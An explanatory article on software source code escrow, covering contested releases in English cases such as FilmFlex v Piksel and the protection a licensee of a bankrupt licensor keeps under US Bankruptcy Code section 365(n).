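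Terminating the licence would be quicker still, because the escrow then ends for that licensee. The licensee could challenge a wrongful termination, but that adds another dispute. Iron Mountain's 2005 agreement is safer in this respect because the licensor cannot cancel it alone, although it can run for no more than five one-year terms. The simplest protection is a sentence that keeps the escrow in force until any pending release request is resolved.

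Under SourceFile's form, the loser pays the winner's reasonable attorneys' fees. That should deter a financially healthy licensor from sending a false objection, but it will not deter one that expects to be insolvent before the award.

### Does waiting defeat the purpose?

A program that needs repair may be useless by the time a court rules. Štorha concludes that these arrangements rarely serve their purpose, because the licensor can withhold its consent. She bases this on contract terms and bankruptcy law, not on a count of actual requests. Her conclusion applies less well when the licensor has closed, because there may be nobody left to object, and the agent can then release the code in about a month. Delay is a much bigger problem when the licensor is still trading and denies that its support is inadequate.

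The licensor's reply is that a tribunal can compensate a licensee for delay but cannot make a disclosed secret secret again. This is a good argument, but its weight depends on the length of the wait and the strength of the licensee's claim. Suppose a hospital loses $10,000 a day without working payroll software, and a wrongful disclosure would cost the licensor $5 million. On the timeline above, a 98-day wait costs the hospital $980,000. If *p* is the probability that the release condition has really occurred, demand release does less expected harm when:

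*p* × $980,000 > (1 − *p*) × $5,000,000

That requires *p* to be above about 84%. If the arbitration takes a year, the wait costs $4.03 million and the threshold falls to about 55%. The figures are invented, but they show that the licensor's case for secrecy is much stronger when arbitration is fast. A licensor that wants to keep the right to object should therefore be willing to accept a short deadline for the ruling.

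The $5 million probably overstates the harm in many cases. SourceFile's form requires the licensee to keep the code confidential, and a hospital is unlikely to start selling payroll software. The risk is greater if the licensee, or a contractor it hires, competes with the licensor. As a compromise, the escrow agent could release the code during the dispute only to an independent contractor, who could repair the fault and give the hospital a working program without showing it the source code. The licensor would still have to trust the contractor, and the hospital would have to pay for one, but neither would bear all the harm from a slow ruling.

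## How have courts ruled when a solvent licensor refused release?

In December 2014 the licensee FilmFlex, which streamed films for companies such as Virgin Media, asked an English court for much the same compromise. It wanted the source code of its streaming platform from Piksel, the company that had built and maintained it, and proposed that only Aditi, an outside developer, should see the code until a court had ruled. The High Court judge, Barling (2014), refused in *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd*. Two months later, after an expedited trial, a second judge, Rose (2015), decided that FilmFlex was entitled to all the source code.

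### Two lists of release conditions

Piksel began work on the platform in 2007. In June 2012 the companies signed a long-term services agreement. Under it, Piksel owned the platform as it stood on 24 June 2011 and gave FilmFlex a perpetual licence to use and modify it. FilmFlex owned whatever Piksel created specifically for it after that date. FilmFlex paid Piksel more than £7 million over the whole project.

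The services agreement also required Piksel to deposit the code with the escrow agent NCC if FilmFlex asked, and clause 9.10 set out five release conditions. Later in 2012 the two companies and NCC signed an escrow agreement based on NCC's printed form, which had its own list of release conditions in clause 6.

| Event | Services agreement, clause 9.10 | NCC's form, clause 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Piksel becomes insolvent | Yes | Yes, through events such as winding up or receivership |
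| Piksel breaches its duties | Any material or persistent breach of the services agreement | Only a material breach of the duty to keep the software package up to date |
| Either company terminates the services agreement | Yes (part of the same condition as breach) | No |
| NCC terminates the escrow agreement | Yes | No |
| Control of Piksel changes | Yes | No |
| FilmFlex appoints someone else to work on the platform | Yes | No |
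| Piksel ceases business, or the relevant part of it | No | Yes |
| Piksel transfers its rights to a company that does not adopt the escrow agreement | No | Yes |

The condition about appointing someone else is unusual because the licensee can meet it whenever it likes. FilmFlex met it on 17 November 2014 by appointing Aditi. Relations with Piksel had worsened since May, when Vubiquity bought FilmFlex. Piksel regarded Vubiquity as a direct competitor. In September FilmFlex had asked for the code written since June 2011, and Piksel sent a file that FilmFlex called functionally useless.

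Piksel accepted that the appointment had taken place. It argued that clause 6 had replaced clause 9.10, and that none of the events listed in clause 6 had happened.

### Why FilmFlex could not have the code before trial

FilmFlex applied to the court on 24 November. Virgin Media wanted a new function that would let viewers buy films as well as rent them, and FilmFlex said Aditi needed about three weeks with the code to see whether the platform could support it. Piksel thought a proper review would take much longer.

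English judges decide such applications by a test from a 1975 case, *American Cyanamid*. The applicant must first show that there is a serious question to be tried. The judge then asks whether damages would compensate the applicant if it had to wait and went on to win, and whether the other side could pay them. If so, the judge normally refuses the order. Otherwise, the judge asks whether damages would compensate the other side if the order turned out to be wrong. The applicant must promise to pay those damages, a promise called a cross-undertaking. If damages might be inadequate for both sides, the judge weighs the "balance of convenience", mostly by comparing the harm from wrongly granting the order with the harm from wrongly refusing it.

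The parties agreed to treat FilmFlex's claim as arguable so that the hearing would fit into two hours. This may have hurt FilmFlex, because its best argument turned out to be based on its contract, and the judge had little opportunity to consider it.

FilmFlex's solicitors had already estimated its losses at $2.5 million for a replacement system, $600,000 to move customers to it, and more than £2 million in lost profit over five years if Virgin Media went elsewhere. They warned of other losses too, but Barling saw no great difficulty in valuing a lost contract or even a lost chance of one. Piksel's solvency helped it keep the code, because its audited accounts showed net assets of more than £22 million and it could probably pay damages.

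Piksel's own potential loss was harder to measure. Its chief technical officer said that Aditi, a potential competitor, would learn how Piksel's software worked and could not "unlearn" it. His only example was the module that decides whether a viewer is entitled to watch a film. FilmFlex replied that every video-on-demand service needs such a module and that Aditi must have built many. The judge thought the possible loss too uncertain to dismiss at an interim hearing. Nobody could police how Aditi's engineers used what they remembered, so nobody could calculate the damage.

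The safeguards offered were also weak. In a letter written the day before the hearing, Aditi promised to use the code only as FilmFlex instructed and to return or destroy it on request. Piksel objected that this left FilmFlex to set the limits. Piksel was not a party to the confidentiality agreement, which did not cover its information. A licensee using a contractor this way would do better to choose one that does not compete with the licensor and have it sign a confidentiality agreement directly with the licensor. Those steps would have removed the two easiest objections in this case, though not all of them.

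The judge also found that FilmFlex had probably exaggerated the urgency. In its first witness statement, FilmFlex stressed a presentation at a Las Vegas trade show and mentioned Virgin Media almost as an afterthought. By FilmFlex's own account, Virgin Media would probably accept delivery by the middle of 2015. No evidence showed how long the development work would take, and FilmFlex could not give Virgin Media a firm commitment anyway until a court had settled its rights.

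He refused the full order but offered to hear argument about releasing the part of the code that FilmFlex undisputedly owned. A week later he ordered an expedited trial limited to whether the contracts entitled FilmFlex to the code. The trial began 60 days after that order. A trial can realistically start that quickly when the parties disagree only about the contracts' wording, but this would be much harder if they also disagreed about the quality of three years' support.

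### Three routes to the same code

At trial, FilmFlex argued that it had three separate rights to the code, and Rose accepted all of them.

**Joint instruction.** FilmFlex conceded that it could not demand the deposit from NCC, since no clause 6 condition had occurred, but argued that Piksel had promised in clause 9.10 to help it get the deposit released. The judge agreed. She held that a term of the escrow agreement, at least an implied one, required NCC to release the deposit if both companies told it to. The companies were free to agree elsewhere on when Piksel had to join in that instruction, and they had done so in clause 9.10.

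Piksel's counsel argued that clause 9.10 only recorded what the parties had once expected the escrow agreement to contain, and that the different contract they later signed should prevail. But the evidence did not suggest that anyone had changed their mind. Both companies already had NCC's form when they negotiated the services agreement, and clause 6 had not changed since. They later exchanged emails about the form, but there was no sign that they had discussed its release conditions. On Piksel's reading, FilmFlex would have given up most of its rights to the deposit without anyone mentioning it.

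The judge saw no real conflict between the two lists. Clause 6 governed what FilmFlex could demand from NCC, while clause 9.10 governed what FilmFlex and Piksel owed each other. If the lists had conflicted, she would have followed a 2003 judgment by Lord Bingham and preferred the terms the parties wrote themselves to those in NCC's printed form. The form was plainly not written for this deal. It still included conditions for licensors who were individuals or partnerships, and Piksel warranted in it that it owned all the deposited material, although FilmFlex owned part of it.

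This makes the mismatch that Morgan Lewis warned about less dangerous, at least in England. But the licensee still needed a judge to make the licensor cooperate, and the result depended on the evidence. Piksel's argument would have been much stronger if the emails had shown the companies bargaining over clause 6. Joint instruction also helps little if the licensor has closed and nobody is left to sign. If the two lists must differ, a sentence in both contracts can state which one prevails.

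Clause 9.11 gave FilmFlex "access" to the source code on request throughout the agreement. Piksel argued that this meant looking at NCC's copy, perhaps to check that it was up to date. The judge thought it would be odd to expect an escrow agent to let a licensee's engineers inspect its servers at any time. The right also applied from the start of the services agreement, when NCC might not yet have had anything to inspect.

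Piksel argued in the alternative that FilmFlex could look at the code on Piksel's servers but not take a copy. FilmFlex's counsel compared this to a hotel giving guests access to a swimming pool, which means they may swim in it. The judge also concluded that FilmFlex was entitled to a copy, relying on the contract's definition of source code, which included whatever was necessary to use, reproduce, modify and enhance the software. Nobody could do those things just by looking at about three million lines of code on Piksel's servers. A licensee whose contract defines source code more narrowly might not win this argument, so it is safer to write "a complete copy" than "access".

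FilmFlex owned the newer code and had a licence to modify the older code, but it had no usable copy of either. Piksel's counsel summed up his case as "it's escrow or nothing and in the events which have happened, it's nothing". Piksel compared the code to a painting, because an artist who sells a picture may keep the copyright but cannot demand the picture back.

Rose did not find the comparison helpful, because a company that sends somebody a copy of its code still has the code. She relied on four facts:

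1. FilmFlex had the right to copy and modify the whole platform.
2. It could exercise that right sensibly only with the source code.
3. Piksel had a copy and FilmFlex did not.
4. Piksel could supply a copy and keep its own.

A reasonable observer would conclude that Piksel had to supply a copy of the code on request. Meeker describes the reverse danger, in which a licensee obtains the code but has no permission to modify it.

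Most software licensees could not use this route. An ordinary licence lets the customer run the object code, which it already has, and often forbids modifying it. Even a present grant of rights might not help the customer before release, whereas FilmFlex's licence took effect at once.

Piksel also objected that FilmFlex could now hire other engineers and replace it entirely. The judge thought the companies had agreed to this. The contract let FilmFlex buy the same services elsewhere and required no minimum purchase from Piksel, and that freedom would have been of little use without the code. Piksel still had some protection, because FilmFlex could use Piksel's part of the platform only for its own business and could not sell it.

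FilmFlex was entitled to a copy it could keep, change as it liked, and pass to another company without involving Piksel. So Piksel had to let a competitor see the know-how the court had protected in December. I think the earlier refusal was still reasonable, because it delayed FilmFlex by about two months, whereas nobody could have undone a disclosure to Aditi if Piksel had won.

### Three disputes outside escrow

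English judges have faced the same choice in cases where the outcome did not depend on an escrow release. These cases are useful because an escrow clause does not change the test for an interim order.

In 2001 Mr Justice Laddie ordered early delivery of source code in a dispute described in Pinsent Masons' *Psychometric Services Limited v Merant International Limited*. Psychometric Services (PSL), which tested job applicants for employers, had hired Merant to put its tests online for no more than £195,000. The work grew, the parties removed the cap, and PSL paid over £700,000. Merant wanted another £960,000. The websites had defects, but the parties disagreed about how serious they were and who had caused them. PSL wanted another developer to fix the defects. Both sides accepted that PSL would probably go into liquidation without the source code.

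PSL's contract gave it ownership of the "software deliverables", which the judge thought would normally mean object code only. But the contract also promised PSL a licence to use the source code and build on it, and allowed PSL to change suppliers if it was dissatisfied and had paid £195,000. Changing suppliers would have been pointless if the new one could not see the source code.

The judge then compared the possible losses. Merant would lose £960,000 if PSL received the code and never paid. Without the code, PSL would probably collapse, and Merant would lose the same amount. Merant's only hope of payment was for PSL to stay in business. The judge ordered delivery and did not require PSL to provide security, because it had none to give.

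Merant had wanted to keep the code as leverage to get paid, but it lost that leverage before anyone had decided whether PSL owed the money. Pinsent Masons also points out that, on the same reasoning, a healthier company with the same contract might have been refused the code.

O'Farrell (2022), in *Transparently Limited v Growth Capital Ventures Limited*, rejected a similar plea for delivery of an unfinished platform for negotiating divorce settlements. The customer, Transparently, had agreed to pay the developer £200,030 in cash and £139,570 in its own shares. It paid the cash, then terminated the contract because it considered the software late, incomplete and full of bugs. The contract obliged the developer to hand over the source code after termination for any reason, but only once Transparently had issued the shares, which it had not done.

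The judge therefore found no serious question to be tried, but she went through the rest of the test in case she was wrong. Transparently said that it was almost out of cash and could raise more only if it had the code, but produced no management accounts to prove this. It had estimated its future lost profits at more than £19 million, so a court could put a figure on its claim. It had no money to honour a cross-undertaking. The judge pointed out that Transparently could issue the shares, take the code, and argue about the shares later.

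DLA Piper's *TCC sees through claim for mandatory injunction to deliver up software* (2022) advises customers to negotiate different handover terms for termination caused by the developer's breach. Such terms would have helped the customer in this case, because the share condition applied regardless of fault. A customer could also agree to pay any disputed sum into a neutral account, so that the developer has security for payment without withholding the code.

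The most recent dispute concerns *Six Days in Fallujah*, an unfinished video game. In October 2025 its developer, Victura, gave publishing rights to Secret Mode and an associated company in return for up to $8 million of development funding. According to Lewis Silkin's *Game developer and publisher battle over step in rights* (2026), the publisher had a "step-in right" to take over development and receive the full source code if Victura failed to meet a milestone after two resubmissions. The publisher's share of net revenue would also rise from 50% to 75%.

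The publisher rejected version 0.6 because of long loading times and computer-controlled characters that froze. It also rejected two resubmissions, and said it had stepped in from 1 May 2026. Victura said it had already terminated the agreement on 29 April, and accused the publisher of planning the rejection to get the code. Each side asked for control of the game until trial. Mr Justice Richards refused both requests on 17 August, as Solicitors Journal's *High Court refuses to hand either side the 'keys to the kingdom'* (2026) reports.

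Victura lost mainly because it could not show that it had the money to finish and publish the game. The publisher had the money and the expertise. But Victura had spent over $50 million on the code and the publisher only $2.6 million, and there was a serious question whether the publisher had deliberately caused the milestone to fail. The judge also worried that a new team would need so long to understand the code that the handover might achieve little. He suggested that Victura let the publisher evaluate its newer version, 0.8, and that the two sides negotiate.

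Bristows' *A step-in to the unknown* suggests that escrow may remove one of the main practical barriers to stepping in by keeping a current copy of the code outside the developer's control. But Victura could have blocked the release of that copy with a contrary instruction. Only release on demand would have given the publisher the code in May, and Victura would then have borne the risk that its accusation was true.

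### What persuades a judge to order early delivery

| Dispute | Right to the code | Loss without early delivery | Developer's loss if the order proved wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSL, 2001 | Strong support in the contract | Liquidation, which both sides expected | Little beyond a debt it would probably lose anyway | Ordered |
| FilmFlex, 2014 | Arguable, by agreement | Lost business that a court could value | Know-how in a competitor's hands | Refused |
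| Transparently, 2022 | Conditional on shares it had not issued | Possible collapse, with thin evidence | Damages that Transparently could not pay | Refused |
| *Six Days in Fallujah*, 2026 (publisher's application) | Seriously disputed | Loss of control over the game until trial | Control of code that had cost over $50 million | Refused |

Four applications are too few to establish a reliable rule, but a clear right to the code evidently matters a great deal. O'Farrell took the principles from *Nottingham Building Society v Eurodynamics*, reported in 1993. A judge should choose the course that risks the least injustice if it turns out to be wrong. An order to do something is usually riskier than an order to refrain, so the judge may ask for a "high degree of assurance" that the applicant will win at trial. The judge can grant the order without that assurance if refusing would do much more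 harm than granting it. In *Nottingham*, the judge had that assurance, partly because the customer's right to the software after termination did not depend on payment.

The applicant also needs to show harm that money cannot repair, so the figures a licensee prepares for a damages claim can defeat its request for an early order. Both FilmFlex and Transparently had this problem. The hospital in the payroll example would have it too if it could show only a loss of $10,000 a day. Its case would be stronger with evidence that nurses were leaving because it could not pay them, or that it was closing wards.

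The parties' finances can matter in ways that seem unfair. An insolvent licensor cannot pay damages, which favours early delivery and was another reason for the order in the Nottingham case. A wealthy licensor can resist by showing that it could pay them. A licensee close to failure needs the code most urgently but cannot honour a cross-undertaking. This counted against Transparently and Victura but did not prevent PSL from getting an order. PSL's case differed mainly because Merant had little to lose. Merant had already given notice to end the contract and, in the judge's view, wanted only its money.

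Judges will also be wary if the licensee has too much control over whether the release condition is met. Bristows notes that the publisher's right to reject a milestone depended heavily on whether it considered the work "satisfactory", and recommends objective acceptance criteria. If the contract had set limits on loading time and the number of frozen characters in a standard test, Victura would have found it harder to argue that the publisher had invented the failure.

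The time until trial affects how much harm a refusal does. Pinsent Masons says a dispute about software quality may take more than a year to reach trial, which PSL could not have survived. FilmFlex expected a full hearing within weeks. A licensee may therefore want to ask for an expedited trial as well as an interim order, which is how FilmFlex got its ruling.

### Other contested releases

Published rulings on whether a solvent licensor must release a deposit are hard to find. General web searches turn up only *FilmFlex*, though legal databases might well contain others, including some from other countries. IPKat's *Giving meaning to source code escrow agreements* (2015) says there had been "comparatively few escrow cases", and the law firm Fieldfisher also calls them rare. The American dispute between Amazon and Exari concerned an escrow release, but the 2015 order decided only which tribunal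 should go first.

One licensee took its escrow agent, Guard-IT, to arbitration. This account comes from a press release by Guard-IT (2024), which won. In 2022 the licensee, based outside the United States, requested release three times. The licensor sent a contrary instruction each time, and Guard-IT kept the code. The licensee then began the arbitration against Guard-IT alone, seeking damages, and the arbitrator later allowed the licensor to join. After 18 months, the arbitrator rejected every claim against Guard-IT and awarded the company its legal fees and arbitration costs.

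The parties' names and the details of the award are confidential, so we cannot tell whether the licensee had a good claim to the code. But the result is unsurprising, because the usual contract terms protect an agent that stays out of the dispute. Suing the agent left the licensee's real dispute, with the licensor, unresolved and added the agent's costs to the bill.

A Texas case about access codes is closer to the third route in *FilmFlex*. ExxonMobil had paid Gensym $960,000 for a perpetual licence to software behind an alert system at more than thirty refineries and chemical plants. The software needed a code to start, and Gensym supplied temporary ones. In 2011, after the companies failed to agree on a price for optional maintenance, Gensym declined to provide further codes, and ExxonMobil sued. Gensym then supplied a three-month code to avoid an injunction.

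In *ExxonMobil Global Services Company et al v. Gensym Corporation et al*, a US federal judge declared in March 2013 that Gensym had to provide whatever codes ExxonMobil needed to use the software, even if ExxonMobil did not buy maintenance (Rainey, 2013). ExxonMobil would have to pay for maintenance to get codes for upgrades and new versions. The ruling rested on the wording of the licence, so it is not authority for a general right to source code, but it does show that an American judge has refused to let a licensor use a technical lock to make a customer buy a service that the contract called optional.

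Few cases reach a published judgment, probably for several reasons. Many escrow agreements send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, and Guard-IT's award became public only because the winner announced it. If the licensor has closed, there may be nobody to object, and if it is bankrupt, the dispute moves to a bankruptcy court. Guard-IT reports that it has handled many amicable releases and describes the 2022 claim as its first legal challenge in 25 years.

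Solvent parties also have reasons to settle. A licensor may prefer repairing a fault to risking the loss of its code, and a licensee may prefer replacing the software to waiting for a ruling. Lewis Silkin says that companies usually resolve disputes about game milestones before anyone sues. The scarcity of judgments is therefore poor evidence of how often escrow works, because the law reports leave out both the licensees who got repairs after threatening to ask for the code and those who gave up and bought something else.

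## What does section 365(n) give the licensee of a bankrupt licensor?

Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the licensee of a bankrupt licensor keep its licence, and the escrow rights attached to it, if it goes on paying. Congress added the section after a federal appeals court in 1985 let a bankrupt licensor cancel a licence because it could sell the technology for more if it were not licensed. A solvent licensor can resist releasing a deposit, but it normally cannot cancel a licence for that reason.

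### Lubrizol and the 1988 Act

Richmond Metal Finishers owned a metal-coating process. In July 1982 it gave Lubrizol a non-exclusive licence to use the process, and 13 months later it filed for Chapter 11. The process was its main asset. Richmond's president testified that the process would be easier to sell or license if Lubrizol had no rights in it, so Richmond asked to reject the licence.

The Fourth Circuit's *Lubrizol Enterprises, Inc. v. Richmond Metal Finishers, Inc.* (1985) allowed the rejection. The judges found the contract executory because each side still had duties. Richmond had to tell Lubrizol about other licences and match any lower royalty, while Lubrizol had to keep accounts, pay royalties and keep the process secret. The judges then deferred to Richmond's business judgement and gave no weight to the harm to Lubrizol. Courts defer in this way unless the debtor has acted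 in bad faith or grossly abused its discretion.

Lubrizol could claim damages but could not keep using the process, even though its contract allowed continued use after a breach by Richmond. Contreras says Lubrizol had already paid a significant amount for the licence. The opinion gives no figure, and according to it Lubrizol had never used the process. A hospital that lost its payroll software in the same way would be much worse off.

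The judges accepted that their ruling could have a "general chilling effect" on dealings with companies in financial difficulty. But Congress had written special protections for tenants and union members and none for technology licensees, so the judges thought the remedy was up to Congress.

Some other courts were less strict. The House Judiciary Committee's *Bankruptcy and Intellectual Property Amendments* (1988) describes *Petur*, a case in which a judge refused to allow a rejection that would have put the licensee out of business. A licensee could not know which approach its court would take. The committee's example was a computer manufacturer that builds its machines around another company's microchip technology. Buying the technology outright would remove the risk, but many licensees could not afford to, and the licensor might not want to sell. The committee disliked adding another special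 exception to section 365, but it decided that this problem could not wait for a general reform.

*Public Law 100-506* (1988) added subsection (n) to section 365 for bankruptcy cases filed on or after 18 October 1988. The subsection's current text in *Title 11* of the U.S. Code is the same except that it drops a duplicated "to". The latest amendment to section 365 listed there dates from December 2020.

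The Act protects licensees of "intellectual property", which it defines as trade secrets, patented inventions, patent applications, plant varieties, works protected by US copyright law, and mask works (the layouts of computer chips). The definition does not include trademarks. Source code usually qualifies as both a copyrighted work and a trade secret.

Subsection (n) applies only to an executory licence that is still in force when the licensor files for bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute cites a case, *AGI Software*, in which the licence had ended before the petition and the licensee got no protection. A licensee that has fallen behind on its payments therefore risks losing this protection, because the licensor may have grounds to terminate the licence before filing.

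### Paragraph (1): terminate or retain

If the trustee rejects the licence, the licensee can treat it as terminated, provided the rejection is a serious enough breach to justify that, and claim damages. Alternatively, it can retain its rights for the rest of the contract and for any extension it is entitled to take. A hospital with three years left and an option to renew for another five could keep its payroll software for eight years.

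A licensee that retains its rights can enforce an exclusivity clause, but it cannot get a court order making the trustee carry out the licensor's other duties (specific performance).

The licensee keeps its rights "as such rights existed immediately before the case commenced". Suppose the payroll licensor files for Chapter 11 on 1 June 2027, finishes a new version in August, and rejects the hospital's licence on 1 October. Is the hospital entitled to the August version?

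Courts have disagreed about which version of the technology the licensee can keep, according to *Rejection of Intellectual Property License Agreements Under Section 365(n)* (Meisler, Ziff and colleagues, 2010). Some limited the licensee to the technology as it stood on the filing date, which would exclude the August version. In *Centura Software*, a California bankruptcy court excluded only upgrades made after rejection, so the hospital would get the August version. The wording of the statute favours the filing date, but the rejection date is often more practical, since it may be hard to remove an improvement that the licensee has already built into its own products. Meisler and colleagues found only a handful of published decisions on how section 365(n) applies, so newer rulings could easily have changed the balance.

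The same phrase can leave conditional licences unprotected. In *Storm Technology* (2001), the licensor filed for bankruptcy before the condition that would start the licence was met, and the court held that there was no existing licence for section 365(n) to preserve. A licensee whose permission to use source code begins only on release could face the same result, which is one reason to insist on a present grant.

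A single bankruptcy court decided *Storm*, and the legislative history is evidence against its reading of the statute. Raymond quotes the Senate report on the 1988 Act, which says that Congress meant to cover licences that depend on a future event, such as regulatory approval of a drug. The court considered this history but thought the statute's words were plain enough to override it.

### Paragraph (2): the price of staying

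A licensee that retains its rights must pay all royalties due under the contract, and it gives up two ways of recovering its losses.

The first is set-off, which means subtracting what the other side owes you from what you owe it. Suppose the hospital owes $80,000 in royalties, and the licensor's failures have cost it $50,000. With a right of set-off, the hospital would pay $30,000. Under paragraph (2), it must pay the full $80,000 and claim the $50,000 as an unsecured creditor. If unsecured creditors receive five cents on the dollar, the hospital gets $2,500 back, so losing set-off costs it $47,500.

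The licensee also waives any claim under section 503(b) that arises from performance of the contract. That section covers the expenses of running the estate after the filing, which rank ahead of ordinary unsecured debts. If the licensor took the hospital's money between June and October but provided no support, the hospital could not use section 503(b) to get priority for its claim.

The related doctrine of recoupment, which lets a party reduce a payment because of a claim arising from the same transaction, may soften this a little. FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* reports that courts have allowed it for certain advances made by licensees. Meisler and colleagues are less sure that it would work for damages, because courts often use "set-off" to mean both set-off and recoupment, and Congress may have done the same.

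### What retention cost in Prize Frize

*In Re Prize Frize, Inc* (Noonan, 1994) shows that the cost can be high. Prize Frize owned the technology for a vending machine that made french fries. It signed an exclusive licence on 6 March 1991 and filed for Chapter 11 six days later. The licensee owed a licence fee of $1,250,000, with $300,000 due within ten days and the rest at $50,000 a month, plus a percentage of its sales.

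Encino Business Management, which had taken over the licence, stopped paying the monthly fee in September. It said a design defect had taken the machines out of service, which under the contract would have suspended its payments for up to 180 days. Prize Frize then asked the court to approve its rejection of the licence and to make Encino choose between giving up the licence and keeping it. Encino wanted to keep it.

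| Part of the licence fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already paid, by subtraction | $500,000 |
| Overdue, seven payments from September to March | $350,000 |
| Still to come, eight payments of $50,000 | $400,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,250,000** |

Encino had to pay the $350,000 within seven days of its election and then keep paying $50,000 a month. Keeping the licence would therefore cost it $750,000, plus the percentage of sales.

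Encino argued that it owed only "royalties", and that the contract used this word for the percentage payments but called the fixed sum a "license fee". Noonan said the argument was not frivolous but rejected it because both payments were for the use of the technology, and the parties could not change that by naming them differently. The House committee had likewise told courts to look at a payment's substance and ignore its label.

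Encino's other, better argument was that part of the $1,250,000 might have been the price of promises that rejection had ended. Prize Frize had promised to defend infringement suits and had warranted that the design was free of material defects. The appeals court did not decide the issue because Encino had not raised it in the lower courts.

A software licensee can protect itself by having the contract price the licence and support separately. If a hospital pays $120,000 a year for "licence and support", the trustee can argue that the whole amount is a royalty, even though the support has stopped. If the contract sets $80,000 for the licence and $40,000 for support, the hospital has a good case for paying only the $80,000. The split has to be realistic, because a court that looks beyond the contract's labels can also disregard an artificially low licence fee.

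In this case the bankrupt licensor, not the licensee, used section 365(n), to make the licensee either pay or give up the license. Raymond cites a 1994 article by Patrick Law, who found only two decisions applying the section. In both, the licensor had used it to force the licensee to choose.

### Paragraphs (3) and (4): obtaining the code

A licensee that has chosen to retain its rights can send the trustee a written request under paragraph (3). The trustee must then hand over any intellectual property it holds, to the extent the licence or a supplementary agreement provides for this. The trustee must also not interfere with the licensee's contractual rights, including a right to get the material "from another entity", which in an escrow is the escrow agent.

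Paragraph (4) covers the period before rejection, which can be long. In Chapter 7, the law treats a licence as rejected if the trustee does not assume it within 60 days, unless the court allows more time. In Chapter 11, the trustee can usually wait until the court confirms a reorganisation plan, although the licensee can ask the court to set an earlier deadline. Raymond explains that without paragraph (4), the trustee could delay the licensee's rights indefinitely by putting off the decision to assume or reject the licence.

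During this period, the licensee can again make a written request. The trustee must then either perform the contract or hand over the intellectual property the contract promises. Since the trustee can choose to perform, a licensor that is still fixing the hospital's payroll faults can withhold its own copy of the code. But the ban on interfering with rights against an escrow agent applies whichever option the trustee picks. The licensee need not elect anything yet, and the waivers in paragraph (2) apply only after an election. It therefore has good reason to send the request soon after the filing.

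If the trustee assumes the licence, the licensee may be even better off. The trustee must first cure most existing defaults, or give adequate assurance that it will do so promptly. It must also compensate the licensee for its financial losses and give adequate assurance of future performance. The hospital would then get its support back and might not need the source code.

### How escrow comes within the section

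Section 365(n) never mentions escrow. It protects escrow through two phrases, "any agreement supplementary to such contract" and "any embodiment of such intellectual property".

The Senate report, which Raymond quotes, explains the first phrase with an escrow example. A licensor agrees to supply a product made with its secret technology. It leaves the secret information with an escrow agent, who is to release it to the licensee only if the licensor becomes unable or unwilling to supply the product. The escrow terms go into a separate document because the agent is also a party. The word "supplementary" brings that document within the section, so the licensee keeps its rights under both agreements even if the trustee rejects the escrow agreement too.

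An embodiment is a physical form of the intellectual property. The Senate report lists "computer program source codes" as an example, along with prototypes and the genetic material needed to make some biotechnology products.

The report then sets two requirements for obtaining an embodiment:

1. The parties must have agreed before the bankruptcy petition that the licensee would have access to it.
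2. It must have physically existed on the day of the filing.

A hospital that asks for an escrow agreement in the week after its licensor files is too late to meet the first requirement. The second requirement limits what a licensee can get even from a well-drafted agreement. If the programmers never wrote build instructions, the trustee does not have to write them. If they wrote them but never sent them to the escrow agent, the licensee may be able to get them from the trustee under paragraph (3), but only if a contract entitles it to them. A licensee's contract should therefore cover the current code and documentation wherever they are, not just what the agent holds.

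It would also be sensible for the escrow agreement to identify the licence and state that it supplements that licence. This matters most for a two-party agreement, which the licensor may have signed with the escrow agent years before the licensee bought the software. A trustee could argue that such an agreement does not supplement any particular licence. The two contracts in the Senate's example are more closely connected.

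Section 365(n) preserves the release conditions the parties agreed to but adds none. If the hospital's escrow agreement allows release only when the licensor ceases business, a licensor that keeps trading in Chapter 11 has not met the condition, and neither the agent nor the trustee has to hand over the code. If the release condition is the bankruptcy filing itself, the Bankruptcy Code's restrictions on ipso facto clauses may make it unenforceable.

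The section also does not mention contrary instructions. The trustee could object to a release and argue that the objection is not interference, because the escrow agreement gives the licensor a right to object. That argument seems persuasive if the parties really dispute whether the release condition has been met, but it is much weaker if the trustee knows that support has stopped and objects only to gain time. A licensee facing such an objection could ask the bankruptcy court to enforce the ban on interference, which might be quicker than arbitration.

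### What the licensee loses

The House committee wanted the bankrupt licensor to have essentially no duties after rejection except to turn over existing technology and permit its use. The licensee therefore loses:

- **Maintenance and support.** The trustee need not repair faults, however serious they are.
- **Updates.** The licensee has no right to versions written after rejection. The duty to send new versions to the escrow agent presumably ends as well, so the deposit will become out of date.
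- **Training and testing.** A hospital that takes over its payroll software cannot require the licensor's engineers to explain it.
- **Warranties and indemnities.** If another company sues the hospital for using infringing code, the estate does not have to defend it.
- **Specific performance of the licensor's other active duties.** The licensee can enforce exclusivity, but it cannot compel the trustee to develop a promised feature or connect the software to a new system.

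The licensee can claim damages for these losses as an unsecured creditor. The committee noted that the claim may be smaller than if the licensee had terminated, because the licensee still has the technology.

Meisler and colleagues point out a possible loophole in the statute's bar on specific performance "of such contract", a phrase that could mean the licence alone. A licensee with a separate support agreement might then argue that it is a supplementary agreement that the trustee must keep performing. They found no case in which a licensee had tried this argument. It would probably fail, because the section preserves rights "to such intellectual property", and a promise to provide support is hard to describe as such a right. Accepting the argument would also defeat the committee's aim of freeing the estate from costly duties.

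Most of the licensee's own duties continue. The committee's test releases it only from duties so closely tied to the licensor's lost obligations that enforcing them would be unfair. The hospital would still have to keep the software confidential, for example, but it could probably ignore a clause requiring it to use only the licensor's engineers for repairs.

### Mission Product and rights outside the definition

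For three decades, trademark licensees had no such protection. In *Centura Software*, the bankrupt licensor had licensed both a program and its brand name. The licensee kept the program under section 365(n) but had to take the name off the packaging and still pay the full royalty.

The Supreme Court closed this gap in 2019 in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*. Tempnology owned the rights to sportswear designed to stay cool during exercise. In November 2012 it gave Mission licences to its technology and trademarks and some exclusive distribution rights, according to Christopher Lin's preview of the case for the *George Washington Law Review*. Tempnology filed for bankruptcy in September 2015 and asked to reject the agreement. The First Circuit had held that Mission had lost its right to use the trademarks.

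The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one. Section 365(g) calls rejection a "breach", and Justice Kagan gave the word its ordinary meaning in contract law. An analysis by SCOTUSblog describes her example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it every month. If the dealer stops servicing it, the firm can sue for damages, but the dealer cannot use its own breach to take the photocopier back. Likewise, a bankrupt licensor that rejects a license can be liable for damages but cannot use the rejection to revoke the licensee's rights.

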